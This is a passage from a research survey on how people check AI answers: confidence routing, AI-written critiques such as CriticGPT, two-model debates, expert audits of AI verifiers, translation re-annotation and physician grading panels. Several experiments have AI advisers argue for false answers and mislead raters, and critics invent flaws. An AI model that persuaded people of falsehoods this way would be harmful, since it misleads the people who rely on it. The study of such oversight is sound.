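In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's and Gemini's stated confidence had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68, which is better than guessing, but many wrong answers still had high confidence. In one task, people and models decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. On 39 of the unsafe instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while people got it right. The router compared Sonnet's agreement with itself to the agreement among raters and gave ties to the AI, so it never used the people's answers on these instructions. Another routing rule chose Gemini for every question and so used none of the 418 available human corrections.

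A router can also assign questions based on their content instead of on confidence. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did well on facts they could find with one search, while the AI was better at questions that required several steps. Shi and colleagues turned such observations into written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them. It sent 98% of the FACTS Search questions to people, and accuracy on that task was 4.2 points lower than the AI's alone, though the difference was not significant. Across all eight tasks, this router did about as well as the AI alone.

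The failure of these rules on new tasks gives some support to a criticism of Sampura's plans by Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute. She told Bloomberg that the industry relies too much on general benchmarks and should test systems for particular uses. For fact-checking, that would mean setting the cutoff using sentences like those the raters will see, and resetting it when the model or the raters change.

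A developer could also have people check a random sample of the sentences that the AI is sure about. In the DeepMind data, about one in 13 of the AI's verdicts on such sentences was wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors. Correcting so few would not improve the labels much, but counting them would give an estimate of how many errors the router lets through. For that estimate to be useful, the people checking the sample would have to be better at it than the AI, which ordinary raters in that study were not.

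## AI-written critiques and debates

Developers can use routing to find the sentences that need human review, but the rater still has to work out what is wrong with them. Researchers have built AI critics that list alleged flaws in an answer and tie each one to a particular passage, so the rater can check them one at a time. Other researchers have two models argue for opposing answers, and the rater decides which is right.

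### Training a critic

For the invented biography of Marie Curie, a good critique would quote "She died in Paris in 1934" and point out that she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. A bad one might quote "grew up in Warsaw" and wrongly object that she grew up in Kraków. Both objections look the same to the rater, who has to find out which one is right.

OpenAI developed two early models that critique text. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one of them, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. The model also learned to predict whether people would find a given critique helpful.

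Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code. Its training went roughly like this:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug in writing.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
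3. Models write several critiques of the altered program, and the contractor ranks them.
4. The researchers use these rankings to train the critic through a reward model, as developers do with ratings of chatbot answers.

A contractor who inserts a bug into a program knows whether a critique has found it. Contractors agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unaltered programs, and critic models trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests.

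### Flaws in summaries and bugs in code

In the experiment on summaries, people looked for as many flaws as they could find. Some of them also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, with the most promising at the top, and could adopt one with a click. These people found about 50% more flaws than those who saw no critiques, and took only slightly longer.

They might have adopted false objections, of course. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and check afterwards what others had found. The writers also judged whether the other reported flaws were real:

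| Misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were real | 73% | 71% |
| Real flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| False flaws reported per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. People were about as reliable with the critic as without it, but they reported more flaws with it, and therefore more false ones. They still missed over half of the hidden flaws.

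This is only indirect evidence about factual errors. Most of the AI-written critiques pointed out that a summary had left something out, and reports of inaccuracies rose only modestly.

The main CriticGPT results are about code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each one. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and other contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Those mistakes were probably easier for people to find, since a person had already spotted each one.

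McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's critiques to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques covered serious problems more fully than critiques by unassisted contractors, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped mostly by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints, though the edited critiques still contained more of these than critiques people wrote alone.

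The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% got a similarly poor rating.

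The difference between 6% and 24% may not reflect a fourfold improvement, because the two groups of answers don't seem to be comparable. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had objected to, while the 6% apparently covers answers rated flawless, whether or not the critic had objected to them. The reviewers had also just read the objection, and some may have accepted a false one. The result also doesn't show how many of the problems were factual errors.

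### The cost of invented flaws

The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, and the more likely it is to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their program generates 28 candidate critiques for each answer and keeps the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + *k* × number of passages criticized.

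A larger *k* gives longer critiques. The standard setting produced four comments on average. The researchers don't know which setting would give the best training data, because finding out would mean collecting ratings and training a model for each setting.

A hypothetical example shows how invented objections can cancel a critic's benefit. A rater checks 100 statements, of which 10 are false. On her own, she catches 4 of the false statements and wrongly rejects 2 true ones. A critic then raises 15 objections, 7 justified and 8 invented. Three of the justified objections concern errors she has already found. She accepts 3 of the other 4, but also 3 of the 8 invented ones.

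| | Rater alone | Rater with critic |
|---|---|---|
| False statements caught (of 10) | 4 | 7 |
| True statements marked false (of 90) | 2 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |

The rater catches three more errors and makes three new ones, although she is twice as likely to accept a justified objection as an invented one. In general,

change in correct verdicts = new justified objections accepted − invented objections accepted.

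This tradeoff gets worse as answers improve. If only 2 of the 100 statements were false and all the rates stayed the same, the critic would help the rater catch 0.6 more errors on average but lead her to reject 3.3 more true statements. A developer who wants to find as many errors as possible might still use the critic and have someone else check the statements she flags. A developer who uses her verdicts directly as reference labels would be better off without the critic.

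In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how often human and AI reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers are correct. They had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI agents that could read the authors' files and search the web. A criticism counted as correct if its main point was right and clearly stated.

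| Reviewer | Correct criticisms |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated person on each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Lowest-rated person on each paper | 79.1% |

About one AI criticism in six was wrong or unclear. Most of the incorrect ones came from ignorance of a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents, or exaggerating minor issues. Assessing the criticisms took the scientists 469 hours, nearly ten minutes per criticism. When a second scientist assessed 908 of them, the two disagreed 14% of the time about whether a criticism was correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A rater who knew less about the subject would have more trouble telling good criticisms from bad ones.

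Asking several AI reviewers would help less than asking several people. A criticism from one AI reviewer made the same point as a criticism from another 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Two AI reviewers that agree may share a mistake, though Kim and colleagues did not measure overlap among only the incorrect criticisms. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms made points that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct.

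These percentages would probably be lower for chatbot answers. Almost any scientific paper has real weaknesses, but many chatbot answers contain no factual errors, so any factual objection to them is wrong. In the invented example, 7 of the critic's 15 objections are justified. If only 2 of the 100 statements were false, about one objection in seven would be justified.

### Two debaters and a rater

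A critic only argues against an answer, so the rater never sees a defense of it. In a debate, two people or models argue for opposite answers and reply to each other for several rounds. A rater, whom researchers usually call the judge, then decides between them. The paired explanations that Si and colleagues tested also covered both sides, but neither responded to the other.

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If a debater invents a fact, the opponent has an incentive to point that out. The rater may then be able to settle a question that she couldn't answer alone.

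Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with 19 people from New York University, most of them on its debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories. Debaters could read the story, but the rater saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other raters questioned a single expert who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

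Raters were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with one expert (p = .04). The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added the single-expert sessions months after the debates had begun. They also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no benefit from debate. GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the only adviser, raters were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

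Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and picked the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. Human raters were right 88% of the time with debates, 78% with one adviser, and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers.

In separate tests with automatic judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while a more persuasive single adviser led to fewer. Greater persuasiveness helps a single adviser mislead people, but in a debate it also helps the opponent expose false claims.

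### When the rater can read the text

Two earlier experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (both 2022) found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* gave raters one argument for each answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added counterarguments. People wrote all the arguments and earned bonuses when raters chose their side. The questions came from the same collection that the two positive studies used, but these raters could look at the text for up to five minutes.

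| Experiment | Access to the text | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to five minutes | 74.8% | | 72.2% |

Abstentions (7–8% of the verdicts) count as not correct in the last row. With only 16 raters, the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

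Raters who can't read the text see only what the experts show them, which in Michael and colleagues' debates was 3.5% of the story on average. A dishonest expert working alone can leave out the sentence that settles the question, and this happened in 52% of the cases where a rater with one human expert chose wrongly. In a debate, the opponent can quote that sentence. A rater who has the text can look for it herself, so the opponent adds less.

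Another difference between the studies is that raters without arguments in the two-round experiment still saw the quotations that the arguers had picked out. The earlier experiment had already found that such quotations made people more accurate. The arguments around them produced no measurable further gain.

Raters of chatbot answers can usually search the web, so their situation is closer to that of Parrish and colleagues' raters. DeepMind's raters could search too, and those who saw a debate did no better than those without AI help. Debate is more likely to help with material that a rater can't read or understand in the time available, such as a large collection of specialist papers. The experiments with hidden stories imitate only part of this problem, because anyone can understand a quotation from a short story.

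### Claims about the real world

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used factual claims instead of fiction. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Participants gave a first verdict, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then gave a final verdict. The models could cite scientific sources, and the single adviser defended the false side about half the time.

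Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with one adviser. Among skeptics, the gap was about 5 points and not statistically significant (p = .2).

The small change with one adviser conceals two large ones. The published counts allow a separate calculation for advisers who defended the truth and those who didn't:

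| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser defending the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser defending a falsehood | 61% | 37% |

Few real advisers are wrong half the time. If a single adviser is right with probability *q* and people respond to it as they did here, their accuracy is

84% × *q* + 37% × (1 − *q*).

This reaches debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. With an adviser that is right more often, people would get more answers right overall by listening to it alone than by judging a debate. But they would be right on only 37% of the questions where the adviser was wrong, compared with about 70% with a debate if debates work equally well on those questions. Debate could therefore be better for finding a model's errors even where it gives lower overall accuracy.

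True claims may not be naturally more persuasive than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead, but only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. The experiments used one persuader at a time, so they don't show that debate fails. They suggest that an unsure rater needs a debater who produces good evidence, because a true claim won't be more convincing just because it is true.

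### Looking for evidence that the AI is right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested help with a more typical adviser, which gives its own answer and is right 75% of the time. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They made a first guess and then questioned an OpenAI model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

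Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, although this comparison was unplanned.

Each person had one such question, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. Most of the other successful participants had caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would make their mistakes harder to catch this way.

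The second experiment gave people web access and much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers recorded how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They earned $17.50 per question. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The AI-written questions made no significant difference to accuracy. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead people in a useful direction.

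People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion.

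The experiment can't rule out that the questions GPT-4 got wrong were also the ones where web pages were most misleading. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a large group who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer, but they had only ten such people. Together, these ten were right 73% of the time, but their individual scores varied widely. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer, and two others scored 58% and 50%.

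Everyone in the main experiment gave their own view first, so that step evidently isn't enough to prevent the problem. A rater also has to see the answer she is rating. A developer could instead have one person research the question without seeing the answer and another compare the findings with the model's answer. The results from those ten people suggest that the choice of researcher would matter a great deal.

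## Experts auditing an AI's objections to their labels

In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues had experts give their own verdicts on claims before seeing an AI's, an order Recchia and colleagues also used. An AI verifier then checked the same claims, and the experts had to reconsider any where its verdict differed from theirs.

The claims came from deep research reports, long documents that AI agents write after searching the web. One report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and a hard one can take hours to check. Adding a second expert, the usual remedy, worked poorly in a pilot. Annotators were slower and made more mistakes when a report was even slightly outside their specialty, and second annotators tended to defer to the first.

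### The procedure

The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, and each had at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in their area. Each expert wrote six research questions, had AI systems answer them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main results cover 621 claims from 15 reports, which implies only five experts at three reports each.

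The procedure, which Huang and colleagues call Audit-then-Score, works like this:

1. The expert labels every claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, without AI help.
2. An AI verifier searches the literature and gives its own verdict on every claim, with reasons.
3. Where the verdict matches the current label, the label stands.
4. Where they differ, the expert receives the AI's verdict and evidence as an objection.
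5. The expert compares the objection with the reasons already on file, and accepts it if its evidence is stronger.
6. Accepted objections replace the old labels, which produces a new version of the label set.
7. The researchers score the AI's verdicts from step 2 against the new version.
8. The process repeats from step 2 with another AI verifier.

The order of steps 6 and 7 matters because it lets the AI get credit for finding an error that the expert missed, once the expert accepts its evidence. But it also means that researchers score the AI on labels it helped to revise.

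To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621. They made 120 of these false by altering sentences from the reports. In one, they changed persistence from one of the factors associated with better listening scores in 245 Duolingo learners to the primary factor. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source.

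### Four rounds of labels

The experts worked alone in the first round and then audited three AI verifiers in turn:

| Round | AI verifier | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden claims right (of 143) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | None | 621 | 65.5% | 87 | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 115 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 122 | 85.3% |
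| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 130 | 90.9% |

The counts of correct labels are calculated from the percentages. Errors on the hidden claims fell from 56 to 13. (Elsewhere the paper puts the second audit at 86%, a difference of one claim.)

The three audits together added about 53% to the time the solo round took. In the first audit, reviewing a disputed claim took a little over half as long as labeling a claim from scratch. In the later audits it took about 30% as long, and by then the experts knew the reports and the evidence better.

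The workload might have been lighter with an ordinary sample of claims. The researchers deliberately oversampled claims that SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 flagged as doubtful and used the same system as the first verifier, so it raised many objections.

Building the full set of 944 claims, including 323 that the researchers' own team labeled, took more than 400 hours. That is at least 25 minutes per claim, or about $13 at the experts' average pay of $30 an hour, compared with about $7.50 in Niwa and colleagues' study. The AI verifiers cost much less, at $0.62 per claim for the first and $1.16 for the second.

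A developer could save money by auditing only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues simulated this with the data they had already collected, leaving the label unchanged whenever the simulation skipped a dispute:

| Share of disputes audited | After first audit | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
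| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Skipping a quarter of the disputes in each round lowered the final result by only 1.4 points, probably because a later verifier often raised the same objection. The simulation may overstate how well partial audits work, though, because experts in the real study had worked through all the earlier disputes before the third audit. An expert who had skipped half of them would know the evidence less well.

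The researchers also tried accepting a change only when a second AI approved it as well. This raised accuracy after the second audit from 86% to 88% but lowered final accuracy from 90.9% to 90.2%, a difference of one claim.

### Which objections the experts accepted

Huang and colleagues also published a table that shows, for each hidden claim, whether the expert was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the expert was right afterwards. Its totals match the first audit, so it doesn't cover the two later ones. Converted from percentages to claims, it looks like this:

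| Expert at first | AI | Claims | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 corrected, 8 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 still right, 4 changed to wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | All 16 still wrong |
| Right | Right | 64 | All 64 still right |

When the experts had made a mistake and the AI correctly objected, they accepted the objection 80% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave in 17% of the time (4 of 23 claims). In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser defending a falsehood persuaded at least about two in five of the people who had been right. Specialists with written reasons on file may well be harder to mislead, but 23 claims is a small sample, and the true rate at which they give in could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 39%.

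Overall, the experts chose the right side in 51 of the 63 disputes. The audited labels were right on 115 of the hidden claims, compared with 104 (72.7%) for the first AI and 87 for the experts before the audit. Settling every dispute correctly would have raised the total to 127.

Even a perfect auditor would have stopped at 127, because the expert and the AI both got the same 16 claims wrong. When the AI repeats the expert's mistake, it raises no objection, so the expert has no reason to look again. Only a verifier that doesn't share the mistake can prompt the expert to recheck the claim. Later verifiers must have done this at times, because the final total was 130, so the experts corrected at least three of those 16 claims in the second or third audit.

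### What the hidden claims measure

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false. A person who rejected every claim without reading it would score 83.9%, well above the experts' solo result and slightly above their result after the first audit.

This doesn't make the improvement meaningless, but it changes what the scores measure. The paper doesn't report how many of the experts' mistakes were missed errors and how many were false alarms. The totals do set limits. Working alone, the experts judged 87 claims correctly, and at most 23 of those can have been true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 false ones. The same reasoning works for the later rounds:

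| | Hidden claims right | False claims caught (of 120) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 87 | 64–87 | 53–73% |
| After first audit | 115 | 92–115 | 77–96% |
| After third audit | 130 | 107–120 | 89–100% |

Even in the least favorable case, the detection rate rose by about 17 percentage points between the solo round and the third audit.

The hidden claims provide much less evidence about false alarms, because only 23 of them were true. If all 13 remaining mistakes were false alarms, the experts would have rejected 57% of the true claims. That is very unlikely, because only 27% of the 501 claims that the researchers hadn't altered have a final label of "unsupported". Assuming that the experts rejected false claims at least as often as true ones, their false alarm rate on those 501 claims was at most 27%, so they weren't rejecting everything.

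The experts could still have leaned towards rejection when the AI disagreed with them. In each of the 63 disputes over hidden claims, one side considered the claim supported and the other didn't. If true and false claims were equally likely to be disputed, a person who always sided with the doubter would have been right in about 53 disputes, two more than the experts. Careful weighing of the evidence and automatic distrust of disputed claims would therefore score similarly on this test. In an ordinary report, where most claims are true, automatic distrust would cause many false alarms. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would have distinguished the two approaches.

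### Other explanations for the improvement

The experts knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them. The researchers revealed the test claims only about a month after the last audit, so knowing which claims were tests doesn't explain why the experts improved. After the reveal, the experts agreed with the intended answer for all but one of the test claims.

The effect of simply checking a claim again is harder to rule out. Experts saw the same claims over several rounds, and the instructions encouraged them to reconsider. By the third audit, they might have been seeing a claim for the fourth time. No comparison group re-checked its own labels without an AI, so the study can't show how many of the 43 corrections required one.

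The design also doesn't separate the effect of repeated audits from the effect of a better verifier, because each audit used a stronger system than the last. A single audit with the GPT-5 version might have achieved most of the gain at a lower cost. Huang and colleagues found that the improvement from the second audit to the third was statistically significant when they allowed for differences between reports (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 7.9 points). That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether the better AI or the additional round was responsible.

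Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better auditors than one-shot labelers. A developer would also want to know whether the experts were still contributing much by the end. The GPT-5 verifier alone agreed with the final labels on 87.2% of all 621 claims, but this isn't comparable with the experts' 90.9%, which covers only the hidden claims, where false statements were about twice as common. The published precision and recall imply that the verifier caught about 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejected about 8% of the true ones, measured against labels it had helped to revise. Its solo accuracy on the hidden claims appears only in a chart.

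AI systems could also do some of the auditing. When one verifier judged between its own verdicts and another's, the final verdicts were more accurate on the hidden claims than those of the audited verifier alone. This was true even when a weaker system audited a stronger one. So at least part of the benefit comes from combining two sets of evidence, whether or not a person combines them. Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly AI auditors for future versions, and to bring experts back once accumulated changes affect more than 5% of the labels.

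### Second looks at translations

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025) directly measured the effect of a second look in another field, translation. Eighteen professional translators marked the errors in machine-translated news articles. They then received translations that already contained marks, which they could delete, change or add to. The existing marks came from the same translator, a colleague or an AI system, and nobody told them which.

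In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German. All are percentages of the marks that the translator started with:

| Source of the existing marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10.9 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 81.3 / 83.4 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| A colleague | 25.3 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
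| An AI system | 28.7 / 24.9 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 48.0 / 47.5 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

Translators who re-checked their own error marks deleted about a tenth of them and added 30–41% more. They had no new information and no objection to answer, so they had apparently missed the newly marked errors the first time.

If a second look had the same effect on Huang and colleagues' experts, it could account for much of the first audit's gain. The experts caught 64 to 87 false claims on their own, and 30% more would be 19 to 26 additional catches, compared with a net gain of 28 correct labels. But the effect would probably be smaller, because the experts had to give a verdict on every claim and so were less likely to overlook an error than translators, who have to notice errors anywhere in a text.

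Translators added so many marks to the AI's mostly because the AI systems had marked so few errors. Translators working from scratch had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. Those who started from the AI's marks ended up with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times as many, so they marked about as many errors as they would have without the AI. A translator who went over her own work twice ended up with 19–31% more marks than after one pass.

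Riley and colleagues had no answer key to show whether the additional marks were correct, so they checked whether two separate groups of translators agreed more after re-checking. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German. Neither group had seen the other's marks, so copying can't explain the increase. However, agreement remained low, and both groups could still overlook the same errors.

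Measured against these re-checked marks, translators generally did better when they started from the AI's marks than when they started from scratch. They also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Starting from an AI's marks therefore looks worthwhile for a developer who can pay for only one pass, at least with professionals who will add what the AI missed.

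Less careful raters might approve whatever they see. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to check whether names in a text were linked to the right Wikipedia pages. The workers approved more than 99% of the links in every dataset, whether people or programs had made them. Most links may have been correct, but the researchers also point to the default effect, people's tendency to accept the option in front of them.

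Riley and colleagues tested for this by marking a random word or two as a serious error where no translator had found one. On average, translators left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people kept many more than the rest, including one who kept 78.8%. Random marks should be easy to reject, so these rates probably understate how often people would accept a plausible false objection. Because auditors vary so much, a developer should test them individually. With only one expert per report, as in Huang and colleagues' study, nobody else would correct the labels of someone who accepts most objections.

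Translators who re-read a whole text can find errors that neither a colleague nor an AI had marked. The experts in *DeepFact* had little chance to do this because they returned only to disputed claims. A developer could mix some undisputed claims into each audit without telling the expert which ones they are. Any corrections to those claims would give a minimum estimate of how many mistakes the expert and the AI share, and would show how much a second look helps when the AI has not objected.

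## Physician panels for medical answers

Each expert in *DeepFact* checked reports alone. Researchers who test medical answers often have several doctors grade the same answer, because medical errors can injure people.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is a good choice for a headache. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. One doctor on a panel may notice the error while two others miss it in an otherwise sensible answer. Whether the reference label reflects the error depends on what the researchers ask the doctors and how they settle disagreements.

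### One doctor per answer

Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, used a panel to test Med-PaLM, an early Google model for medical questions. They took 140 questions that members of the public might ask, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is. They collected answers from clinicians, from Med-PaLM and from Flan-PaLM, the general model that they had adapted to make it. Nine clinicians from Britain, the United States and India then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They answered 12 questions about each one. These are some of the results:

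| Share of answers | Clinicians | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 92.9% | 61.9% | 92.9% |
| With inappropriate or incorrect content | 1.4% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| With important information missing | 11.1% | 47.2% | 15.1% |
| Possibly harmful | 5.7% | 29.7% | 5.9% |

Med-PaLM did as well as the clinicians on agreement with scientific consensus, but the graders found inappropriate or incorrect content in about 26 of its answers and in only two of the clinicians'. An answer can agree with the consensus overall and still get a detail wrong. Singhal and colleagues suspect that Med-PaLM's answers left out less because they were longer, but that the extra length also left more room for errors.

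Broad questions about consensus are still in use. The grading instructions in *HealMed* (2026) include a five-point consensus scale, on which a 4 means the answer is mostly aligned with consensus and has only minor imprecision. A panel that uses such a scale needs a separate question about wrong content, or small but dangerous errors may not show up in its labels.

Only one clinician graded each Med-PaLM answer, so the results can't show how often a second clinician would have disagreed. In an earlier trial run, three clinicians graded the same 25 answers from each set of questions, and the researchers revised the instructions until the three graded similarly. The researchers acknowledge that having only one clinician grade each answer afterwards was a limitation.

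### When doctors disagree

Later panels usually have at least two doctors per item. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) relied on majority votes, without discussion among its ten physicians, who graded five models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. All ten graded the answers to 200 of the questions, and two graded each of the rest. If those two left any answer without a majority, another physician graded the question independently. The extra votes settled 2,537 of 2,770 open cases.

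In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), two doctors checked each sentence of AI-written clinical notes, and a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians labeled each statement about a patient, and the majority decided. If all three chose different labels, two more doctors labeled the statement. If those two disagreed, they discussed it, and a third doctor broke ties.

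| Study | Doctors | Doctors per item | Material they could consult | Rule for disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | 9 | 1 | None specified | None |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 | 2 or 10 | A reference answer | Majority, with an extra vote if needed |
| Asgari and colleagues | 50 | 2 | Transcript of the consultation | A senior clinician decides |
| Chung and colleagues | 25 | 3 | The patient's searchable records | Majority, then two more doctors, then discussion |

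None of these studies compared rules on the same items, but an invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose each doctor independently catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of true statements.

| Rule | Errors caught | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 40% | 3% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.3% |
| Two doctors, with an equally skilled third for disputes | 35% | 0.3% |
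| Two doctors, with a senior who settles 90% of disputes correctly | 59% | 0.7% |
| Three doctors who discuss disputes and always settle them correctly | 78% | almost 0% |

Having a third doctor settle disagreements between the first two gives the same result as a three-way majority vote if the third doctor is no better than the others, because a third vote only matters when the first two differ. Using a tie-breaker saves work, since the third doctor sees only the disputed cases. Both methods catch fewer errors than one doctor working alone, but they also raise far fewer false alarms.

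To catch more errors, someone has to consider why the dissenting doctor objected. A skilled senior doctor or a group that discusses the evidence can do this. But the last row holds only if discussions are perfect, and a doctor may defer to a colleague, as second annotators tended to do in the *DeepFact* pilot. Even a perfect discussion would miss the 22% of errors that none of the three doctors noticed.

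### Checking clinical text against the record

Doctors can fact-check a summary of a patient's hospital stay against the patient's records instead of relying on general medical opinion. Chung and colleagues took two summaries for each of 100 patients, one written by the hospital's clinicians and one by an open-weight Llama model. They split the text into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and others single claims. Clinicians marked each statement as supported by the records, not supported, or not addressed. "Not supported" covered statements that the records contradicted or supported only in part. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this, or about seven minutes per statement for three people combined.

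When three clinicians labeled individual claims from the AI-written summaries, any two of them chose the same label 88.5% of the time. On claims that at least one of them labeled "not supported", agreement was only 34.0%. Part of that drop is automatic, because this subset excludes every claim that all three accepted. But 34% is still very low, about the same as if the clinicians had split two to one on every claim in the subset, since only one of the three pairs agrees in such a split (33%).

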